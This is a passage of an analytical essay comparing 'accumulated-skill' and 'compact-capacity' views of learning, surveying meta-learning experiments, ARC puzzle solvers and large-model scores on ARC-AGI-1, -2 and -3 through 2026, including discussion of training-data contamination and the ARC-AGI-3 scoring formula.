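Goddard and colleagues also list changes that made networks fail in other studies. Some networks failed when the inputs followed a different pattern from those in training, some when the type of rule changed, and some when every new rule was at right angles to the practised ones and so had no similarity to them by the usual measure. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) notes that the evidence on these thresholds comes from settings much narrower than in-context learning in general.

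Some encouraging evidence comes from a more practical problem. *Meta-learning for sample-efficient Bayesian optimisation of fed-batch processes* (2026) trained a system to find good recipes for production processes in which operators add ingredients along the way. The tests included processes at the edge of its training range, just outside it and far outside it. Even far outside, the system found good recipes within a few experiments. According to the paper, it could do this because meta-learning had taught it the general structure of such processes, which the unfamiliar ones shared.

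Together, these results fit the accumulated-skill view rather well, because transfer mostly followed shared structure. They are weaker evidence against the compact-capacity view. Byrnes, for example, thinks AI researchers haven't yet found the right algorithm, so he has no reason to expect these networks to transfer widely.

With large language models, it is much harder to say what counts as outside the range. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) points out that researchers often can't tell how much a model's training data overlap with a test. One response is to choose the tasks deliberately. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trains a language model on games such as Minesweeper and blackjack, then tests it on others, such as Mastermind and mazes. This controls the final stage of training, but the pretraining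 data may well have included text about Mastermind.

### A short procedure from long practice

Ridge regression takes only a few lines of code, and *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) proves that a transformer can carry it out. It is harder to establish what a trained network does. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) examined a tiny transformer trained to reproduce least-squares answers and found that it mainly computed the textbook formula, but also used some other mechanism. A later paper, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), builds a transformer that calculates the exact answer. But *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) warns that findings from simplified networks may not apply to standard ones, and that a network may be unable to learn an algorithm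 from data even if it could in principle carry it out.

If trained networks do contain something close to a short formula, a defender of the compact-capacity view can argue that practice is just an inefficient way of finding it. A programmer who knows ridge regression can write it down, and it will work on a new rule without any practice. Evolution might similarly have found a general way of learning and passed it on in the genome. The experiments also show that a stock of skills isn't enough by itself, since a network that had learned 64 regression tasks perfectly still did badly on the next one.

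Defenders of the accumulated-skill view can reply that the formula for ridge regression is short because linear rules are so alike. The formula also contains facts about the practice tasks. It pulls its estimates towards zero because the slopes average zero, and the strength of the pull depends on how noisy the tasks are. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* describes meta-learning in general as giving a network a prior over tasks. Someone who can learn languages, games and cooking may need many procedures like ridge regression, each suited to a different kind of task, and the whole collection wouldn't be compact.

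One of Garg and colleagues' results shows that a broader learning procedure can be less efficient on simple rules. They trained a transformer on rules generated by small neural networks, a much more varied family than linear rules. It could also learn linear rules, which it had not been trained on specifically, but its error after 50 examples was still 0.05, whereas least squares would have been exact after 20. One small network is not much evidence, but if the pattern holds more widely, a single general procedure would be a mediocre learner of most things, and people's speed at learning would depend on more specialised procedures.

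Most of these networks started with very little built in, so the experiments can't show that broad practice is necessary. Designers may be able to replace some of that practice by building in the right structure. Kirsch and colleagues compared their transformer with an earlier system that was designed to treat all the inputs alike and so didn't have to learn this. The earlier system scored higher on all five sets of images.

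## Purpose-built solvers: how much can be done with little prior training

Since 2020, people competing on ARC have also been replacing practice with built-in structure, to very different degrees. Some wrote search programs that learn nothing from data, while others started with language models that have billions of weights. Their entries give a rough idea of how far a system can get with a given amount of training, provided we also count the knowledge its designers put in. They aren't controlled experiments, because each team changed many things at once to win.

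### Searching through programs

The first ARC competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams, and the winning program solved about 20% of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by brute force. It tried combinations of grid operations that its author had written until one turned each example input into the right output, then applied that combination to the test input.

The choice of operations can determine whether a search is feasible. Take the invented puzzle in which the answer is a row in the colour of the largest shape, with one cell for each shape. Suppose the author has written 100 operations, including ones that split a grid into shapes, find the largest, count them and draw a row. The rule then takes four steps, and a computer can easily try all 100 million sequences of four operations. With 100 operations that each affect only a single cell, the same rule might take thirty steps, and no computer could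 try every sequence of that length.

In Chollet's terms, the difference is prior knowledge. Picking one of 100 operations takes about 6.6 bits, so specifying the four-step program takes about 27 bits and the thirty-step program about 199. The better operations therefore supply roughly 87% of the solution before the search begins.

A recent solver called AlexNot also does without a neural network. Case and Danger describe in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* how it evolves programs that compress a puzzle's examples, with help from pattern-matchers based on core knowledge. AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles (13.33%), using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle at a cost of only $0.000035. Anyone can study the public puzzles while designing a solver, so a score on hidden ones would be better evidence.

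### Training on the test puzzle

In 2024 a team called the ARChitects reached 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with test-time training. They started from a language model and trained it to write grids as text. For each test puzzle, the system trained the model further on that puzzle's examples before answering.

Three pairs of grids are very little to train on, so the software makes altered copies by rotating, reflecting and recolouring them. It applies each change to every grid in a copy to keep the copy consistent. If it turns the invented puzzle on its side and replaces orange with blue, the answer becomes a column of four blue cells.

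Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, give the details for NVARC, a later system of the same type:

1. The software makes 128 copies of the puzzle's examples, using 8 rotations and reflections and 16 recolourings. It trains a small set of added weights on these copies.
2. It shows the network the test input in 16 altered versions. For each version, it writes the answer cell by cell and abandons any partial grid whose probability falls to 0.2 or below. At most four complete grids can survive from one version, since five would have a total probability above 1.
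3. It undoes the alterations and checks how probable each surviving grid looks in eight new versions. A grid does well if it turned up often in the search and also looks probable in these versions. The best two become the system's two permitted answers.

The software resets the added weights before the next puzzle, so the system doesn't get better at puzzles during the test the way a person might.

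The copies add nothing to the system's experience in Chollet's sense, because the system made them from the same few pairs. But its designers have built in a useful prior about ARC, that a rule usually still makes sense after a rotation or a change of colours. Test-time training uses this prior and a lot of computation to improve the score.

Nguyen and Trinh also tried NVARC's network without test-time training or the search, and had a separate reasoning model choose among its answers. It scored 10.42% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, while the full system averaged 28.96% over four runs. Much of the score therefore came from work done on the test puzzle, though this comparison doesn't show how much the training and the search each contributed.

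### Synthetic puzzles

NVARC won the 2025 competition with 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at $0.20 per puzzle. The ARChitects came second with 16.53%. NVARC used a version of Qwen3, an openly available language model, with at most 4 billion weights. Its designers trained the model on 104,539 puzzles, about 90% of them synthetic. Language models wrote the synthetic puzzles and the code to generate them. Altered copies brought the total to 3.26 million training samples.

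NVARC, built by a team at NVIDIA, trained on so many puzzles that a person would need roughly four years of full-time work to practise on as many. This estimate assumes five minutes per puzzle, about the average time people take to solve one from ARC-AGI-2. Given that much training, NVIDIA's description of ARC puzzles as impossible to solve through scale or memorization is hard to accept without qualification.

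But more synthetic puzzles don't always help. Nguyen and Trinh built 95,993 from 12,000 rules, checking that each rule behaved differently from the others on a fixed set of grids. They then trained versions of NVARC's network on various mixtures of real and synthetic puzzles. The best version was trained further on real ARC puzzles alone (1,920 records, some of them duplicates), which raised its average score from 28.96% to 31.72%. Better use of the computing time brought this to 33.06%.

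In one of these experiments, skill at synthetic puzzles did not transfer to ARC. The researchers trained a network on 36,000 puzzles generated by 72 short programs. Its accuracy on new puzzles from the same programs rose from 5.8% to 61.7%, but its correct answers on ARC evaluation puzzles fell from 9 out of 47 to 8.

The accumulated-skill view predicts this when two sets of tasks share too few component skills. The larger collection of synthetic puzzles also looked different from ARC. For example, the output had the same dimensions as the input in only 10% of its pairs, against 70% in the public evaluation puzzles. However, NVARC's network had already trained on about 94,000 synthetic puzzles, so it may have had little to gain from more. Most of the comparisons also rest on one or two runs, and repeated runs of an identical system typically differ by about two points, so the comparisons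 are better evidence that the new puzzles didn't help than that they did harm.

The same variation matters for AlexNot. Case and Danger combined it with NVARC and scored 31.53%, which they take as evidence that neural and symbolic methods work better together. That score is only 2.6 points above NVARC's average in Nguyen and Trinh's runs. The gain is plausible, but a lucky run could explain much of it.

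### Starting from random weights

The systems above either use no neural network or start from a language model. CompressARC, built by Liao and Gu, instead trains a new network of 76,000 weights for each puzzle, starting from random weights and learning only from that puzzle.

Training looks for the shortest description of the puzzle, counting both the network and any extra information needed to reproduce the grids. Liao and Gu approach this description by gradually adjusting the network's weights, instead of trying one program after another. According to Chollet and colleagues, CompressARC solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4% of ARC-AGI-2, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card.

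So a preference for short descriptions, with hardly any data, does about as well on ARC-AGI-1 as the hand-written operations did in 2020. But the network's designers also built in some knowledge about grids, so it didn't have to learn it. Its architecture is equivariant, which means certain changes to a puzzle automatically produce the matching change in the answer.

Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has 7 million weights and scores 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. It keeps a draft answer and a separate list of numbers that works like a scratchpad. In each of up to 16 rounds, it updates the scratchpad several times, using the input grid, the draft and the scratchpad's current contents, and then uses the scratchpad to revise the draft.

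*What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that TRM and its predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), train on the example pairs of many puzzles, including the test puzzles, and learn a separate list of numbers to represent each puzzle. At test time the network receives the new input and the puzzle's list, but not the examples. It can't attempt a puzzle unless it has already trained on that puzzle's examples. It is therefore misleading that Chollet and colleagues class both models with CompressARC as networks that start from scratch and use only the examples of one puzzle.

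These networks also train for a long time. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) trained a simplified version of TRM for 100,000 passes through the data, the same number as the original. The data included ConceptARC, a related set of puzzles. The simplified network reached 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2, and was still improving when training stopped. A larger related network, URM, trained for twice as long and reached 53.8% and 16.0% with only one try per puzzle.

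TRM's repeated revisions may matter less than they seem to. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports almost the same scores as TRM's from a small, ordinary transformer: 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Like TRM, the transformer started from random weights and trained on both the training puzzles and the examples of the evaluation puzzles, with the test answers hidden. Training took an hour and a half on one graphics card, and the 67 cents comes to about a sixth of a cent for each of the 400 evaluation puzzles.

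Vakde chose ARC to study learning from few samples, and about a thousand puzzles is very little data by the standards of language models. But the puzzles are unusually helpful, because Chollet and colleagues designed the public training set to introduce all the core knowledge that the tests require, whereas a child has to pick up such concepts from ordinary life. Vakde notes that every concept in the evaluation set also appears in the training set.

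*ConceptARC at Scale* allows a more direct comparison with pretrained models.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) trained VARC, a network with 18 million weights that processes each grid in small patches, on three examples from each of 1,600 puzzles. VARC got 17.59% of the answers right, beating a few pretrained reasoning models, including two versions of Qwen3, but larger and more recent ones did better. VARC usually gets far more training than this. According to *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026), its standard training adds hundreds of thousands of generated examples of the ARC training puzzles, followed by test-time training on each new puzzle.

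### The 2026 results

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set a target of 85% on the private puzzles. Entries could run for at most 12 hours on four modest graphics cards. They could not use the internet during scoring, which ruled out commercial models such as GPT and Claude, but teams could build on openly available models.

Four teams passed the target in the results released on 4 December, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, nearly four times NVARC's winning score a year earlier. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same score. Neither report identifies the model Chen started from or the puzzles it trained on, so we can infer little from the result about how much prior training such a score requires.

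Nguyen and Trinh's own competition entries are more informative about what open models contribute. They scored 44.03% with a Qwen reasoning model that has 27 billion weights, and 56.67% with one that has 125 billion but uses only 6 billion at a time. They removed many of the larger model's less useful parts to fit it into the available memory, and gave it a tool for checking programs against a puzzle's examples.

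The smaller of these two models scored 42.4% in ARC Prize's tests with no limit on its reasoning, but only 1.5% with reasoning switched off. When Nguyen and Trinh trained it to answer directly, using 37,201 mostly synthetic examples, it still scored only 2.08%. So a language model with an enormous stock of knowledge can still do worse than TRM if it has to answer at once. However, TRM was trained on the test puzzles' examples, an advantage this model did not have.

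Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition, which uses unfamiliar games, with a score of 72.56%. ARC Prize (2026) describes the team's June entry, in which a Qwen model with 27 billion weights played each game by writing and running short Python programs. Tufa Labs reported that most of the improvement came from better base models and from letting the model see images of the board, and that hand-made tools made performance worse. The December entry may have worked differently. Even so, the June version is a good example of general prior learning doing better than knowledge its designers added for the task. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), about a rival entry, reports that the competition limited entries to one graphics card and nine hours for all the games.

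Faisal also reports that a model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. That is well above TRM's 8% and also higher than NVARC's winning score in 2025. But "from scratch" only means that the weights started at random, and Faisal doesn't say how many puzzles the model trained on. If it trained on a hundred thousand synthetic puzzles, it would be more like NVARC without the language training than like CompressARC.

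The table compares the main systems. Some scores are for public puzzles and others for hidden ones, so small differences between them mean little.

| System | Weights | What it learned from | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 winner | None | Nothing, but had hand-written operations | 20% | – |
| AlexNot | None | Nothing, but had built-in pattern-matchers | – | 13% |
| CompressARC | 76,000 | The examples of one puzzle | 20% | 4% |
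| TRM | 7 million | ARC and ConceptARC puzzles | 45% | 8% |
| From-scratch model, 2026 | 76 million | Not reported | – | 36% |
| NVARC, 2025 | Up to 4 billion | General text, then 104,539 puzzles | – | 24% |
| Nguyen and Trinh's best entry | 125 billion | General pretraining and reasoning training | – | 57% |

### Knowledge from the designers

The small networks show that a system can solve about half of ARC-AGI-1 without having learned any language or facts about the world. This is evidence against the idea that these puzzles require an enormous stock of earlier knowledge. It is only weak evidence against the accumulated-skill view in general, because TRM and Vakde's transformer did accumulate skills, by training on puzzles that involved the ones they needed.

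CompressARC is better evidence for the compact-capacity view. It learns each puzzle without using earlier ones, guided by the same short principle every time. But it fails on 80% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and nearly all of ARC-AGI-2. A defender of the accumulated-skill view would say it lacks the skills those puzzles require, Byrnes could say it isn't the right algorithm, and its score fits either explanation.

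Pretraining is only one possible reason why pretrained systems outscore those trained from scratch. In 2025 NVARC, which was pretrained, scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, while TRM, which was trained from scratch, scored 8%. But NVARC also had hundreds of times as many weights and far more puzzles to practise on. A fairer test would train the same network on the same puzzles twice, once from random weights and once from pretrained ones, with equal computation for each puzzle. In 2026, within a year of NVARC's result, a network without language pretraining beat its score, which suggests that some of the earlier gap had other causes.

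None of these figures include what the designers learned. Nguyen and Trinh alone report 189 runs on the semi-private puzzles, and across the two 2026 competitions 8,466 teams submitted 98,208 entries. Each score helped a team decide what to keep, so information about the hidden puzzles gradually entered the designs. A defender of the compact-capacity view could compare this to evolution, which also went through many designs before any individual began to learn. If the comparison holds, a solver's small size doesn't show how much learning went into making it, just as the size of the human genome doesn't show how much selection went into producing it.

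## Scores of large models on grid puzzles, 2024 to 2026

ARC Prize tests commercial models such as GPT and Claude, which can't enter its competitions, on a semi-private set of puzzles. These puzzles are hidden from the public but pass through the companies' servers during scoring. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 5% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 98.5% in June 2026. Either models got much better at working out unfamiliar rules, or they had practised on so many similar puzzles that few of the rules were new to them.

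### From GPT-3 to o3

GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o solved 5% four years later. Chollet and colleagues point out that developers had scaled up their language models more than 10,000-fold in that time. The search programs in the 2020 competition had together solved 49% of the private set, so computers could already solve many of the puzzles. More pretraining helped language models a little. According to ARC Prize (2025), GPT-4.5, a later model without reasoning training, scored 10.3%.

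Scores jumped sharply on 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced results from a preview of its reasoning model o3. Chollet reports in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles with six attempts at each. With 1,024 attempts, at a cost of thousands of dollars per puzzle, it scored 87.5%, a gain of only about 12 points for about 172 times the computation. Even with 1,024 attempts, o3 failed about 9% of the public evaluation puzzles, which Chollet considered straightforward for people.

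The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model with less computation available per question. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores of 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at the medium one. At the high setting, o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize left that result off its leaderboard because too many answers were missing. The 82% is probably too high, since the puzzles o3 answered first tended to be easier.

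### What reasoning training added

A language model without reasoning training usually starts writing the output grid at once, so on the invented puzzle about coloured shapes it has to choose a colour for the first cell before it has written down any rule. A reasoning model can write out a guess, such as "the row is always green", check it against the second example, where the row is blue, and try another rule. The reasoning Chollet and colleagues print from several models contains many such corrections.

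Chollet describes an ordinary language model as a store of millions of small programs learned from human writing. Given a prompt, the model fetches and applies the program that fits best. It can be highly skilled at anything its training covers, but it fails on a puzzle for which it has no program. Adapting to something new requires combining stored programs into a new one. Chollet thought o3 did this by searching through possible chains of thought, each acting as a program in natural language. He called o3 a "genuine breakthrough" in adapting to new tasks, though he did not think it was AGI.

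In this account, the stored programs are a stock of skills, as in the accumulated-skill view, but the ability to combine them might be fairly compact.

Chollet was guessing about how o3 works. He compared it to the tree search in game-playing programs, which explore many branches and score them. Melanie Mitchell's *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024) quotes Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought o3 could be just one language model producing text. Mitchell, who has long worked on ARC-like puzzles, didn't know which was right. Chollet's main point doesn't depend on the answer, because a single chain of thought can also put together a rule that the model has never used before.

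A bigger problem is that OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. Mitchell liked ARC because it was meant to require little or no practice. She wanted to see whether o3 could handle variations on the puzzles and the same concepts in other settings. An earlier network had learned to play the video game Breakout very well, but did much worse when researchers moved the paddle up a few pixels.

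OpenAI said it had not trained the released version of o3 directly on ARC, although the model's training data probably included some of the public puzzles. This version still scored about ten times as high as GPT-4o, so most of the improvement did not require deliberate training on ARC. It is unclear how much such training added to the preview version's score, because the two versions also differed in computation and in other training.

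### A harder set of puzzles

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It uses the same kind of grids as ARC-AGI-1 and allows two tries per puzzle. The designers removed every evaluation puzzle that a program had solved in the 2020 competition, and made the new puzzles larger, with more objects and rules. People take an average of 2.7 minutes per puzzle according to one ARC Prize paper and about five minutes according to another, compared with about 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1.

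Many of the new puzzles combine rules that affect each other. In one, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit each into a hole of the same shape. In another, the solver places objects one after another, and each position depends on the previous one. Some rules change with context. For example, shapes stack on the left or the right depending on the colour of their outlines. Other puzzles define their own symbols. In one, coloured rectangles contain holes, and each of the other shapes must take the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes.

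Rules this long are hard to find by brute force and were also too hard for the reasoning models of the time. The released o3 scored 2.9% at its medium setting, and ARC Prize estimated that the preview would score about 4% with six attempts. Chollet and colleagues treat scores below 5% as noise. ARC Prize found that models could reliably discover a single rule that applied to the whole grid, but not several that interacted. When a puzzle used symbols, the models tried mirroring and checked for symmetry but did not treat the symbols as standing for anything. Any general ability o3 had gained to combine what it had learned was limited to fairly short combinations.

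Scores soon passed that limit. In December 2025 the best commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. ARC Prize also tested software from the company Poetiq that had Google's Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and revise its answers, which raised the model's score from 31% to 54%. Most of the later scores in this table come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
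|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | – |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, six attempts | 75.7% | About 4% (estimate) |
| April 2025 | o3 as released, medium setting | 53% | 2.9% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |

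The leading models now do far better than the average adult in the foundation's study, where 66% of attempts succeeded. Their ARC-AGI-1 scores are now too close to rank them. Ten entries since June have scored exactly 98.5%, probably because they all fail the same one or two puzzles, which may be ambiguous.

Not every recent model does well. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which ARC Prize lists in October 2026, scored 22.7% on ARC-AGI-1 and 1.9% on ARC-AGI-2. The gap between it and higher-scoring models could reflect either weaker reasoning or less practice on grid puzzles.

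### Practice on similar puzzles

ARC Prize now suspects that practice explains part of the rise in scores. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) illustrates the general problem with school maths questions. A model trained on three questions of one kind may have to reason through the fourth, while a model trained on 10,000 can often answer a new one by continuing a familiar pattern.

*ARC-AGI-3* explains how a developer could produce this much practice for grid puzzles:

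1. A model writes new puzzles in the style of the public ones.
2. It tries to solve them, and a program checks the answers.
3. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, then repeats the process with the improved model.

The loop could supply millions of puzzles without anyone seeing the hidden ones. The design of ARC-AGI-2 may have made this easier. Its designers matched the difficulty of the public and hidden evaluation sets so that a score on one would predict a score on the other, which also makes the public puzzles good preparation for the hidden ones.

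In Chollet's formula, practice on grid puzzles raises a system's priors and lowers the puzzles' generalization difficulty for it. GPT-6.2's 95.8% could therefore reflect less efficient learning than a much lower score from a model that had never trained on grid puzzles.

The foundation's best-known evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google reasoning model. While working on a puzzle, it referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". The prompt contained only grids of digits and mentioned neither ARC nor any colours, but ARC uses these colours for 3 and 6. A model that picked two different colours at random from ARC's ten would get both right about once in 90 tries. The mapping is not universal, since electrical resistors use orange bands for 3 and blue bands for 6.

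This is strong evidence that Gemini 3's training data included ARC material, which isn't very surprising because the puzzles have been public since 2019. But it is weak evidence that practice explains the model's score, since a model could pick up the colour code from web pages about ARC, and knowing that 3 means green doesn't reveal the rule of a new puzzle. Chollet and colleagues say they can't tell how much familiarity helps, or whether developers intended it.

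At least one developer trained on the puzzles. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 first said that the company had used only the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, but was later corrected to say that the training data came from a reshuffled mixture of the public training and evaluation puzzles. Anthropic did not train on the semi-private set. The two public sets together contain only 800 puzzles.

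New puzzles offer a more direct test. In *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), five models had to do more with each puzzle's rule than produce one output grid: write a program for it, recognise pairs of grids that follow it, invent a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. The models passed all five tests for between 21% and 58% of the rules in the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, but for only 1% to 8% of those in 50 puzzles the researchers made.

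The lower scores on the researchers' own puzzles are roughly what one would expect if familiarity had helped with the public ones. But requiring a model to pass all five tests exaggerates any difference. If the results are independent, a model that passes each test 90% of the time passes all five 59% of the time, while one that passes each test 60% of the time passes all five only 8% of the time. The researchers also judged their puzzles to be harder than ARC-AGI-1, so a moderate difference in difficulty could account for much of the fall.

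Heavy practice doesn't rule out learning, either. Nguyen and Trinh's 36,000 synthetic puzzles did not improve their network's performance on ARC, so a large number of puzzles isn't enough if they are the wrong ones. The designers of ARC-AGI-2 also removed puzzles that the same program could solve, so a well-practised model probably still has to combine familiar parts in new ways. In the training experiments on simpler tasks, networks that practised on enough varied tasks stopped recalling them and began to use a procedure that worked on new ones. Millions of grid puzzles might have a similar effect. The leading models would then be learning each new rule from its examples, but with a procedure that might work only on grids.

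### Whether reasoning depends on knowledge

More broadly, ARC Prize claims that reasoning models can reliably automate a field if the underlying model knows enough about it and answers can be checked. It argues that a model's reasoning is therefore limited by its knowledge in a way that human reasoning is not. Its examples from 2025 are ARC-AGI-2, the International Mathematical Olympiad and competitive programming. All three meet both conditions, so success in them can't show that the conditions are necessary. Testing whether knowledge is necessary requires looking at how models perform without it.

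The games of ARC-AGI-3 provided such a case in the first half of 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, and that both sometimes treated an unfamiliar game as a known one, such as Tetris or Frogger. In July, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3. Whatever it had learned about inferring rules from grids did not carry over well to discovering rules by acting, which supports the foundation's claim.

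The best evidence against the claim came two months later from GPT-6 Astra, which scored 99.9% on the semi-private games under its best conditions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In another run under similar conditions, it needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. The designers had tried to avoid resembling existing games, so the model can't have relied on already knowing these games.

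A defender of the claim could answer that OpenAI had time to train on similar games after ARC Prize published the format. The Decoder raised the same possibility about Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16% in July, but noted that there is no evidence Anthropic trained on the test's own games. If general practice at abstract games counts as knowledge of the field, though, the claim becomes very hard to refute, because any success can be taken as evidence that the model had that knowledge. To test the claim, someone would have to say in advance which fields a model knows too little about.

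The claim about people is weaker. Dubey and colleagues' players were far slower when they could no longer recognize a game's objects from its pictures, and everyone who learned the Sudoku technique in Nam and McClelland's study had taken algebra or geometry in high school. Human reasoning also seems to depend on knowledge, though much of that knowledge is so widely shared that it is easy to overlook.

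A narrower version of the contrast is more plausible. People can solve many ARC puzzles without having seen one before, whereas at least some of the leading models had trained on hundreds. Training a current model on data with all grid puzzles removed would show how much this matters. The released o3 is the closest example so far, and it solved about half of ARC-AGI-1 and almost none of ARC-AGI-2. However, it dates from April 2025, and a newer model trained in the same way might do much better.

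## Scores of large models on unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games that ARC Prize released in March 2026. The player has to work out what counts as winning and collect its own examples by trying moves, whereas a grid puzzle provides all the examples. The best large model scored 0.5% at launch, and in November one scored 100%. Scores rose so fast that it's hard to tell whether models became better at learning in general or had practised on similar games.

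### How the games work

Each game is played on a 64-by-64 grid, and each cell is one of 16 colours. On each turn the player presses one of up to five keys, clicks a cell or undoes the last move, though each game allows only some of these actions. The player then sees the new grid, sometimes after a short animation. Nothing changes between turns, so fast reactions don't help.

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says the games come with no instructions, rules or stated goals. The prompt for models, which *ARC-AGI-3* prints in full, tells them little more than that they are playing a game and should try to win. The games' names are kept secret because a descriptive name might give away the goal, so each game is publicly identified by a four-character code such as cd82.

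Every game has at least six levels. The first is a tutorial, easy enough that random moves sometimes win it (in one game, about once in 355 tries). Later levels introduce new mechanics (rules for how things in the game behave) that the player has to combine with earlier ones. The designers avoided games that only repeated one mechanic on a larger scale.

They also wanted each game to differ from existing video games and from the rest of the set. Their check for overlap within the set, the comparison of program lengths described earlier, can miss overlap between games that have very different solutions but reward the same habits of exploration, such as pressing every key once and noting what moves. A program that already contains the solution doesn't need those habits, so comparing such programs won't reveal that practice on one game would help with the other.

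The public can play 25 of the games. Another 55 are semi-private, for testing commercial models, and the last 55 are fully private, for the competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and use mostly different mechanics, whereas the designers of ARC-AGI-2 had matched its public and hidden puzzles. Lukas Donkers, one of the game designers, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that if the hidden games leaked, AI companies could train on them. For the same reason, ARC Prize keeps scores on the public games off its official leaderboard. To show how little such a score can mean, it released software that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

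### How a game becomes a score

The score compares the model's moves on each level with the human baseline, the median number of moves among the people who finished that level:

level score = min(1.15, human moves / model's moves)²

A model that takes twice as many moves as the baseline has a ratio of 0.5 and scores 25% for the level. One that takes ten times the baseline would score 1%, but ARC Prize stops a model at five times the baseline, where the score would be 4%.

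The game score is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on. *ARC-AGI-3* explains this with a five-level game, where the weights add up to 15. Here is an invented example:

| Level | Weight | Human moves | Model's moves | Level score | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 0.75 |
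| 4 | 4 | 40 | 80 | 25% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0% | 0 |

The total is 4.75 out of 15, or 31.7%. If the model had matched the baseline on the first four levels, it would have scored 10 out of 15, or 66.7%. That is also the highest possible score without finishing the last level, because a second cap limits the game score to the weighted share of levels completed. Without that cap, a model that completed four levels very quickly could have scored 88%.

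(The paper gives the highest possible level score as 115%, but its formula applies the cap before squaring, which allows 132%. This matters only when a very quick level makes up for a slow one.)

The final score is the average over all games. A score of 100% is well above ordinary human play. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

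### Below 1%

ARC Prize had made three of the games public in July 2025 to see how people and AI systems would handle the new format (*ARC-AGI-3 Preview*, 2025). The winner of the preview competition scored 12.58% on three hidden games without using a language model. Its small network learned to predict which actions would change the screen, and the system tried those actions to find a solution by chance.

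At the full launch, on a larger set of games, Claude Opus 4.6 led the large models with 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.40%, GPT-5.4 with 0.20% and Grok 4.20 with 0.10%. Finishing only the tutorial of a six-level game at human speed earns about 4.8% for that game. A model that did this in one game out of ten and scored nothing elsewhere would average about 0.5%.

Two newer models did no better that spring. ARC Prize tried to explain why in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, using 160 of the models' runs on the public games. Its researchers wrote down a winning strategy for each game, had AI coding agents compare it with the model's recorded reasoning, and checked the findings by hand.

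The most common problem was that a model noticed what an action did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to copy a picture in the corner. By its fourth move, Opus 4.7 knew which key turned the bucket, and by its sixth it had seen another key apply paint, but it never worked out how to use the two together to copy the picture.

Models also mistook the games for familiar ones. Because of a resemblance on the screen, GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. It then used its moves to test that theory.

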